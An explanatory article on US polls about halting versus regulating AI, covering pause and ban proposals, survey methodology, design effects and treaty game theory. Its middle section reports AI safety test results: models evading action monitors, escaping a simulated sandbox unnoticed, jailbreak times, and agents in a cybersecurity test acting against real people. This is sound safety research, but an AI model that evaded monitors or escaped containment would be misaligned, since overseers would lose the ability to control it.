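# Public support for halting AI development versus making it safer

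## The demands and the polls that measure them

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and heads of AI companies have argued publicly over how to respond to increasingly powerful AI. Some demand that development of stronger systems stop, temporarily or permanently. Others want development to continue under safety rules. Both camps cite opinion polls, and both can find majority support. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and nearly two thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe. Whether those answers conflict depends on what each demand would do in practice and how pollsters produce their percentages.

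### Where the argument came from

The argument reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Kahn (2023) reported on March 29 that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

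The pause was narrower than many people thought. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff explained that it covered only the largest training runs, perhaps those above some threshold of computing power, and not other AI research or products already on sale. They also conceded that the coordination they hoped for would take longer than six months.

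On May 30, 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who wanted a halt could sign it, as could Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the systems in question.

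The third document is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Lifting it would also require "strong public buy-in". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon among the first signatories. By the institute's count, signatures have since passed 134,000.

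The text sets no procedure for certifying a scientific consensus and no threshold for public buy-in. Because the buy-in condition makes public opinion part of the demand, polls on this subject carry unusual weight. Signatories also disagree about what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes comments collected for the launch. In them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", an objection that safety research would not remove.

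### Seven demands, from the strictest down

A **permanent ban** is a law against building some class of AI systems, with no condition for lifting it. In the 2025 survey, 30% of adults chose a similar option, that superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Another 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. The headline figure of 64% in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is the sum of these two groups.

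The 34% favour a different policy, a **ban or pause until safety is shown**, under which developers may resume after meeting some standard of proof. The October 2025 statement calls for this kind of policy, as does the option labelled "Ban" that the AI Policy Institute put to American likely voters in June 2026. (The Institute is a polling and research group, and AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) flags it as an advocate of caution.) In the Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), that option makes it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. The October statement would let companies build anything short of superintelligence, whereas the Institute's option would stop the next ordinary upgrade. How long either ban would last depends on the standard of proof, and a standard that nobody can meet would make the ban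 permanent in effect.

A **fixed-term pause** ends on a set date, regardless of what people have learned by then. The best-known example is the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, although its term of "at least" six months left the end date open.

Under a **conditional pause**, development halts only if a model shows a dangerous ability that someone named in advance. The Future of Life Institute (2024) said the more careful AI companies follow a loose form of this policy, experimenting until the experiments become "manifestly dangerous" and only then considering a pause. The Institute thought that was far too late. The dispute is over the burden of proof, which a ban until safety is shown would place on the developer. A conditional pause lets work continue until the danger appears, so it helps only if tests can detect the danger in time.

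**Binding safeguards** are legal duties, such as testing, safety standards or outside review, that allow development to continue. One example is the option that the AI Policy Institute labelled "Regulatory guardrails", which would legally require companies to build protections into their most advanced models, including protections against helping to make bioweapons and against evading human control. **Voluntary measures** can have the same content without the legal obligation. The polls that AI Impacts lists include questions about commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, such as security testing before release.

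The mildest demand is **funding for technical safety work**, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Signatories of the 2023 letter wanted "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Such funding forbids nothing, so it is compatible with every other demand on the list. The letter combined three of the seven demands: a pause, binding rules on auditing and liability, and money for research. A person can therefore consistently support both a halt and safety work, and poll majorities for each do not necessarily mean that respondents are contradicting themselves.

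### How a poll is made

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate how the whole population would answer. The estimate is most reliable with a probability sample, in which pollsters choose at random whom to invite. American firms often build standing panels this way. They draw home addresses at random from a postal file, invite the residents by mail, and periodically survey those who join.

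Although these panels invite people at random, the people invited choose whether to take part. In May 2026 AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,117 adults from such a panel. The panel's recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 26.4% of the members invited to this survey completed it, which multiplies out to a response rate of 6.6%.

An opt-in web panel consists of volunteers who answer an advertisement or sign up with a website that offers rewards. Polling one is fast. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the June survey, the AI Policy Institute collected 1,007 interviews from such panels in two days.

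Fast opt-in polls are less accurate than probability-based ones, and the size of the gap is fairly well known for factual questions. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, about 5,000 people in each, and compared the answers on 28 items with government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points on the probability panels and 5.8 on the opt-in samples. Much of the difference appeared to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully and tended to say yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. That habit can clearly distort the results of any question that asks people whether they agree with a proposal.

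The probability panels had errors too, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points because politically engaged people are more likely to join. Researchers can use government records to check how many people smoke or vote, but they have no such records of how many want to ban superintelligence, so nobody can say whether the 5.8-point error carries over to attitudes about AI.

Because no sample matches the population exactly, pollsters weight the answers. If young adults make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. The AI Policy Institute weighted its respondents to match the population on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. Weighting corrects only for the traits it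 includes. If people who join web panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, these weights don't correct for that difference, which could affect their answers about AI.

A poll produces a topline, which is the weighted share of the whole sample that gave each answer, usually printed with the wording of the question. Crosstabs break the same answers down by party, age and so on. The main reason to look up a topline is to check the wording. The charts in the June 2026 report compare safety standards with "an outright ban", which a reader who saw only the charts could easily mistake for a permanent ban. The text of the report explains that the ban was temporary, and the topline gives the exact condition.

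### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample will differ from the population by luck. The margin of error measures that luck. In the standard reading, which Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* sets out, a margin of ±3 points at the 95% confidence level means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value. For a simple random sample the formula is

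margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of interviews. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance miss, and 95% of chance misses fall within 1.96 standard errors. The product p(1−p) is largest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote the margin for an even split and let it stand for the whole survey. Because n sits under the root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

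The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error on a 50% result is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or ±3.1 points. The Institute reported a margin of ±4.2 points.

Weighting is the likely reason for the gap. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, which increases random error. For example, if half the respondents in a sample of 100 have a weight of 1.5 and the other half a weight of 0.5, the result is only as stable as one from 80 people who count equally. (The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, is 10,000/125 = 80.) Statisticians call 80 the effective sample size, and the ratio 100/80, or 1.25, the design effect.

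The design effect multiplies the variance, so it equals the square of the ratio between a survey's published margin of error and the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. For the June survey, that ratio is 4.2 to 3.1, or about 1.36, which gives a design effect of about 1.85. Dividing the 1,007 interviews by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample a little over half its size.

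The Institute did not publish the design effect of 1.85, but the method used to infer it can be checked against a poll that did publish one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,320 adults, reports a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48 percentage points. The formula alone gives ±2.70, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 gives ±3.49, which matches the published margin within rounding. The design effect can also vary between surveys by the same pollster. Eight days after the June survey, the same Institute polled 1,023 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) and reported a margin of ±3.9, which implies a design effect of 1.62.

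| Survey | Interviews | Margin from the formula alone | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 (implied) | about 545 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 18, 2026 | 1,023 | ±3.1 | ±3.9 | 1.62 (implied) | about 630 |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 | ±2.9 | ±3.8 | 1.68 (implied) | about 665 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.48 | 1.67 (printed) | about 790 |
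| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | none included | unknown |

The margin of error in the last row, unlike the others, appears to leave out the design effect. The reported ±2.2 is exactly what the formula gives for 2,000 unweighted interviews, but Bryson Gillette weighted the 2025 sample, which must have reduced its precision somewhat. Pew Research Center warns that pollsters who leave out the design effect overstate a survey's precision. With a design effect like those in the other rows, the margin would be nearer ±3. That compares with roughly ±4 for the June 2026 poll, a smaller gap than the reported ±2.2 and ±4.2, which make the 2025 poll look almost twice as precise.

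The margin of error for the gap between two answers is about double the margin for either one, so a lead of less than about 8 points in the June survey could be due to chance. Subgroups also have wider margins than the full sample. For the roughly 339 Republicans in that survey, the same design effect gives a margin of about ±7 points.

All of this concerns chance error in random sampling, and opt-in panels are not random samples. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has taken different positions on how to report the precision of such panels. Langer (2026) quotes it as saying that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading", but AAPOR's own guidance on such samples (2016) listed the simple formula among four common ways to state their precision. The AI Policy Institute defends its panels by citing a 2023 test in which it paid the polling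 firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got closely similar results. That is reassuring about the Institute's fieldwork but is weaker evidence about the public, because YouGov also relies on volunteers, and two volunteer panels can err in the same direction.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose replacing the usual margin of error in election polls with a total margin of error that also covers bias, meaning error that would skew every repetition of a survey in the same direction. They start from the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The June survey has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If its panel also had a hypothetical bias of 5 points, the combined error would be √(2.1² + 5²), or about 5.4 points, nearly all of it from bias. Ten thousand more interviews from the same panel would hardly change that, so the ±4.2 is best read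 as a minimum.

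## What a halt and a safety programme each assume

Polls measure support for a policy, but people can support the same policy for different reasons. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a safety programme, in which development continues while researchers work on making AI controllable, often agree that very capable AI could do enormous harm. They tend to disagree about five other things.

| Question | Typical case for a halt | Typical case for a safety programme |
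|---|---|---|
| Can people learn to control very capable AI before someone builds it? | Probably not at the present pace | Yes, or well enough, given enough effort |
| Does delay help? | Yes, it lets research catch up | Only if research keeps its pace in the meantime |
| Would rival states keep to a stop? | Yes, if inspectors can track the chips | Doubtful, so careful developers should stay ahead |
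| Can the public trust AI companies to do the safety work? | No, competition makes them hurry | Yes, at least with outside testing or legal duties |
| What is the end goal? | Build it later, or never | Build it carefully now |

Few people hold every answer in one column. Someone can distrust the AI companies and also doubt that China would keep to a treaty.

### Whether control can come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to stop its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues base their case for the treaty on how developers make AI. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour. Nobody can reliably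 identify a model's goals from its weights or set the weights to give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking current models into breaking their rules. The team expects far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. They argue that governments shouldn't accept even a 10% chance of human extinction.

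This argument requires only that control be difficult and slow, not that it be impossible. Defenders of safety work can point to measured progress. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that its testers needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still find some way round every system.

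The findings from December 2026 are worse. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the second system before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and states that "Alignment is not solved". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

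A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the test results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

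If a model no longer writes down its reasoning, researchers can try to inspect its internal activity directly, which is called interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that models increasingly think without putting their thoughts into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

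These results suggest that methods for controlling AI are not on course to be ready before the systems that need them. They don't show how many more years the methods will take, and people can cite them to argue for either a halt or more safety research.

Some of the remaining optimism rests on automation. If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, they might do years of human work in months, and a short pause or none at all might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. First, early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and making them cleverer also makes them more dangerous. Second, the plan needs systems that either have the goal of helping or can be made to do useful work under safeguards, and they think neither is likely. Whether automation can save the safety programme depends on whether AI becomes good enough to do the research before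 it becomes too dangerous to use for it.

Another objection to safety work is that it does harm by making dangerous systems look safe. GabrielKS's *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control* (2026) describes one version, in which patches that work only on today's models prevent minor accidents that might have alerted society to bigger ones. The objection is fair against such patches but much weaker against measurement, because safety researchers produced most of the alarming evidence. AISI found the decline in monitoring by testing for it, and without those tests the models would be just as hard to monitor but fewer people would know.

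### Whether delay helps

A pause gives safety researchers more time, but they benefit only to the extent that they can use it. The following invented numbers illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose that safety research needs 8 more years at its present speed and that a dangerous system is 5 years off. Without a pause, the system arrives 3 years before the research is finished. A 3-year pause delays the system to year 8, and the research finishes just in time if it continues at full speed. If it runs at half speed during the pause, those 3 years produce only 1.5 years of progress, and the research is still 1.5 years short when the system arrives.

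| Scenario | Dangerous system arrives | Safety work done by then | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 5 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 3-year pause, research at full speed | Year 8 | 8 years | None |
| 3-year pause, research at half speed | Year 8 | 6.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 6-year pause, research at half speed | Year 11 | 8 years | None |
| 3-year pause, research at full speed, but development afterwards takes 4 years instead of 5 | Year 7 | 7 years | 1 year |

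In general, the pause has to last 3 years divided by the speed of research during it, so no pause is long enough if research stops altogether.

A halt might slow safety research because researchers need to study frontier models, the most advanced ones available. The AISI results support this worry, because they depended on having a model that could solve 40-minute problems without writing out its reasoning. But the treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so researchers would still have their current models, which they are far from understanding.

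Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to weigh the two. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. For a short pause, the value of each month is

value = m × A − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of the sprint the model has m = 0.086, A = 1.386 and w = 0.002, so a month's delay is worth about 0.117, or 8% of the danger ahead. Late in the sprint the current model is already dangerous and little danger remains to be reduced, so from about month 16 a delay makes things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds exposure.

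Gan takes the chance of catastrophe at full speed to be 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computers that had been improving AI switched to safety research, cuts this to 15%. Gan then assumes, in favour of waiting, that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the sprint and that half of what researchers learn at the start loses its value by then. The best time to pause moves to month 9, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from 30% for an immediate pause. All these percentages depend on assumed inputs, but a critic who wants to wait for better models has to believe that they would help by more than a factor of three, or that early findings would become almost useless.

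Waiting also poses a practical problem because, as Scher and colleagues note, nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection.

The last row of the table reflects a different objection, usually called the overhang. Factories keep making chips during a pause. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have 64 times as much after a 3-year pause. Gan also assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so development would resume at 8 times its previous speed. Several years of progress could then happen very quickly, leaving little time to spot problems.

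The reply is that nobody has to use the extra chips that way. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. But a company whose rivals are restarting on the same day is unlikely to do this voluntarily. This therefore solves the overhang problem only if controls continue after the halt ends, which they would not under a fixed-term pause that simply expires.

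### Whether other states would keep to a stop

If only the careful developers stop, less careful ones catch up. Scher and colleagues accept this, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The first of those estimates may be too short. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, observes that a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and that a leader who has stopped offers less and less to learn. If copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, then

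catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9 and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. But nobody has measured that 80%. Gan worked back to it from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year.

Either way, there is little room for acting alone, so the treaty centres on the United States and China. It would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some developers have already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

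Enforcement depends on the chips, which are expensive and specialised, and frontier work requires thousands of them. Governments would trace existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips at those sites. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting a project.

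Limits on computing power can slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated that slower growth in OpenAI's computing budget could delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The estimate excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software alone.

Any limit on chips becomes less effective as software improves. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)). Developers could then reach it with training runs too small to need approval. Sudden advances could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth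 of computation.

The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance general AI, a step its drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea". *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives them some support. It catalogued past improvements in algorithms, checked how many would have been possible under various caps on computing power, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The drafters think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

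*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check compliance with such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier proposals don't establish how little computing power a violation must need before verification and enforcement become infeasible.

Would states want such a treaty in the first place? The usual pessimistic answer is that each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this. (Two of the seven have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which launched the October 2025 statement.) In their game, each of two states either races or pauses. A state scores 1 if it safely reaches superintelligence first, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C if whoever gets there loses control. W is the winner's advantage. A winner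 that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and if the rival races, it does better to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and σ is technological uncertainty, which makes the race harder to predict. If the states are evenly matched (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if their leaders consider losing control less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9, both pause regardless of what the other does. In between, each wants to pause only if the other does too, so the outcome depends on trust and inspection. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds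 fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A leader who expected uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably put C well above 9. On this model, the obstacle to a treaty is that leaders don't believe the danger is that great. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing and cite open letters, summits, new government institutes and opinion polls. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it is weak evidence of how a government would weigh extinction against losing to a rival.

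The model also assumes part of what has to be shown, that a pause solves the control problem for the state that pauses. That state is still exposed to a racing rival's mistakes, but it can also reach superintelligence first, and its own system is then certain to be safe. The model gives states only two options, racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future work add a third, continuing development with more attention to safety. That third option is the safety programme, so the model can't show that a halt is better than a safety programme.

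States willing to pause would still have to detect cheating in time. In Gan's model of agreements, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly restarts can make the same progress in less time. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. With less warning, more inspection is needed, and eventually inspection costs more than a country gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection delays it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

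Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. Gan's dates rest on assumed payoffs and costs, so they can't refute that plan, but they do show that its most vulnerable part is the warning time, which shrinks as computing power grows. Freezing the world's stock of chips would avoid this problem, but the proposed treaty tracks new chips and lets factories keep making them. Its drafters concede that a country that openly broke the treaty might need little time to build superintelligence. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend that to a decade or more, but they chose the milder version to keep today's AI in use and make agreement more likely.

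The risk also depends on what happens after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish its system can end the danger for everyone. The chance is 79% if the other country goes on to complete its own, less protected system.

### Whether the companies can do the safety work

A safety programme relies on the companies that build the most advanced models, which compete with one another. Scher and colleagues think that even executives who fear a catastrophe would lose too much by stopping alone.

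Anthropic publishes safety goals with deadlines. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. To its credit, the company set a goal specific enough that it could have failed in public. But Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. And the safeguards were meant to stop people from using AI to make chemical and biological weapons, so success reveals little about whether the model itself would stay under control.

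How much such a record should reassure anyone depends on how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic a good choice if safety mainly takes competence and concern for the future, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. On that view, someone could support a halt because they think the task is too hard for the companies at their current speed, even if they don't think the companies are dishonest.

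Outside testing can make up for some of the lack of trust in AI companies, although it struggles to keep up with AI development. AISI acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. It wants to help the industry develop better practices but isn't seeking to make them compulsory. Binding safeguards would go further and would address distrust of the companies without stopping development.

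A halt also requires trust, mostly in governments. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose limits such as shared control between countries and narrow legal powers. It is as uncertain whether those limits would hold for decades as whether the companies would keep their promises.

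### Never, later, or carefully now

The two demands are compatible when the purpose of a halt is to finish the safety research. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the treaty's restrictions once alignment researchers had years of successes behind them and experts agreed that the methods worked on superintelligence. They suggest that development then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Without safety research, those conditions would never be met and the treaty would become permanent. Research can also make a halt easier to sustain. In Gan's model, if both countries commit to the same verified safety research during the pause, each gains more from staying in, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

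AISI has carried out a small pause of this kind. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It suspended its riskiest tests and said that before resuming it would restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran and rethink their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume about two months later. But AISI knew what had gone wrong and had no rival waiting to overtake it, two advantages that a halt to AI development would lack.

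The demands for a halt and for safety work clearly conflict for anyone who thinks people should never build superintelligence. Someone with this view has little reason to support safety research as preparation for building it, and might not want the research to succeed, since success would remove the best-known reason not to build it.

People who all eventually want safe superintelligence can still disagree about what a pause should permit. A safety researcher may want to train a more capable model to see how it fails, but the treaty would forbid training it with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on advancing general AI could also cover some research that makes models easier to control, because that research may make them more useful too. The conflict is greatest for automated alignment research, which may depend on the systems that a halt is meant to prevent.

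Plans for a pause can differ widely in what they let developers build first. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Developers could build AI that can automate AI research and keep it during the five-year pause, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds such systems.

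## Polls that ask about one proposal at a time

Most polls on AI policy summarize a plan in a sentence or two. In a single-proposal poll, the pollster describes one policy and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. The answers show whether people find that policy acceptable, usually compared with doing nothing. They don't show whether people would prefer a different policy, so separate questions can produce majorities for both a halt and continued development under safety rules.

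Answers to questions about a single proposal can leave out a lot, as two invented countries illustrate. In each, 100 people rank three options: strict regulation, a pause, and no new rules.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, pause, no new rules | 45 | 15 |
| Pause, regulation, no new rules | 15 | 45 |
| Regulation, no new rules, pause | 15 | 15 |
| Pause, no new rules, regulation | 5 | 5 |
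| No new rules first | 20 | 20 |

In both countries, 75 people prefer regulation to no new rules and 65 prefer a pause to no new rules. A pollster who asked about each policy separately would get the same results in both. But among the 80 people in each country who want some change, country A prefers regulation to a pause by 60 to 20, while country B prefers a pause by 50 to 30. A pollster has to make people choose between the two policies to tell the countries apart. The AI Policy Institute asked people to make such a choice in June 2026, and required safety standards beat a temporary ban by 66% to 21%.

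### The first polls on a pause

On April 3, 2023, days after the open letter appeared, YouGov asked Americans about a pause, using three versions of the question. In one version, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Between 58% and 61% of respondents supported the pause across the three versions. In the version that included an argument against the pause, 60% still supported it and 21% opposed it.

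The wording doesn't specify who would impose the pause or which kinds of development would stop. A respondent could picture anything from a voluntary break at a few laboratories to a law. When the AI Policy Institute asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", 49% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

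Rethink Priorities, a think tank, repeated the YouGov question on April 14 with more neutral wording. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, worried that mentioning more than 1,000 leaders would show respondents which answer the pollster expected. They wrote instead that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. They surveyed 2,444 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To adjust for an unrepresentative sample, they used a statistical model to predict the answers of each kind of American, then weighted the predictions by how common each kind is.

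In this poll, an estimated 51% of adults supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Compared with the YouGov version that included a counterargument, support was 9 points lower, opposition was 4 points higher and the share taking neither side was 5 points higher.

Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain the drop. It may, but they also changed the sample and the method of adjustment, which can matter just as much. In the same survey, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, whereas Monmouth University asked Americans a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give different wordings to random halves of one sample. Even with the less favourable wording, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents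 by about two to one.

### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks attitudes to AI, asked about stricter measures in a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults from commercial panels between May and July 2023. They weighted the sample to census figures, with a design effect of 1.02 and a margin of error of about ±3 points.

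For most items, respondents read a statement and chose how far they agreed. The statement behind the best-known result was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The Sentience Institute published these results:

| Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Ban on general AI smarter than humans | 63% |
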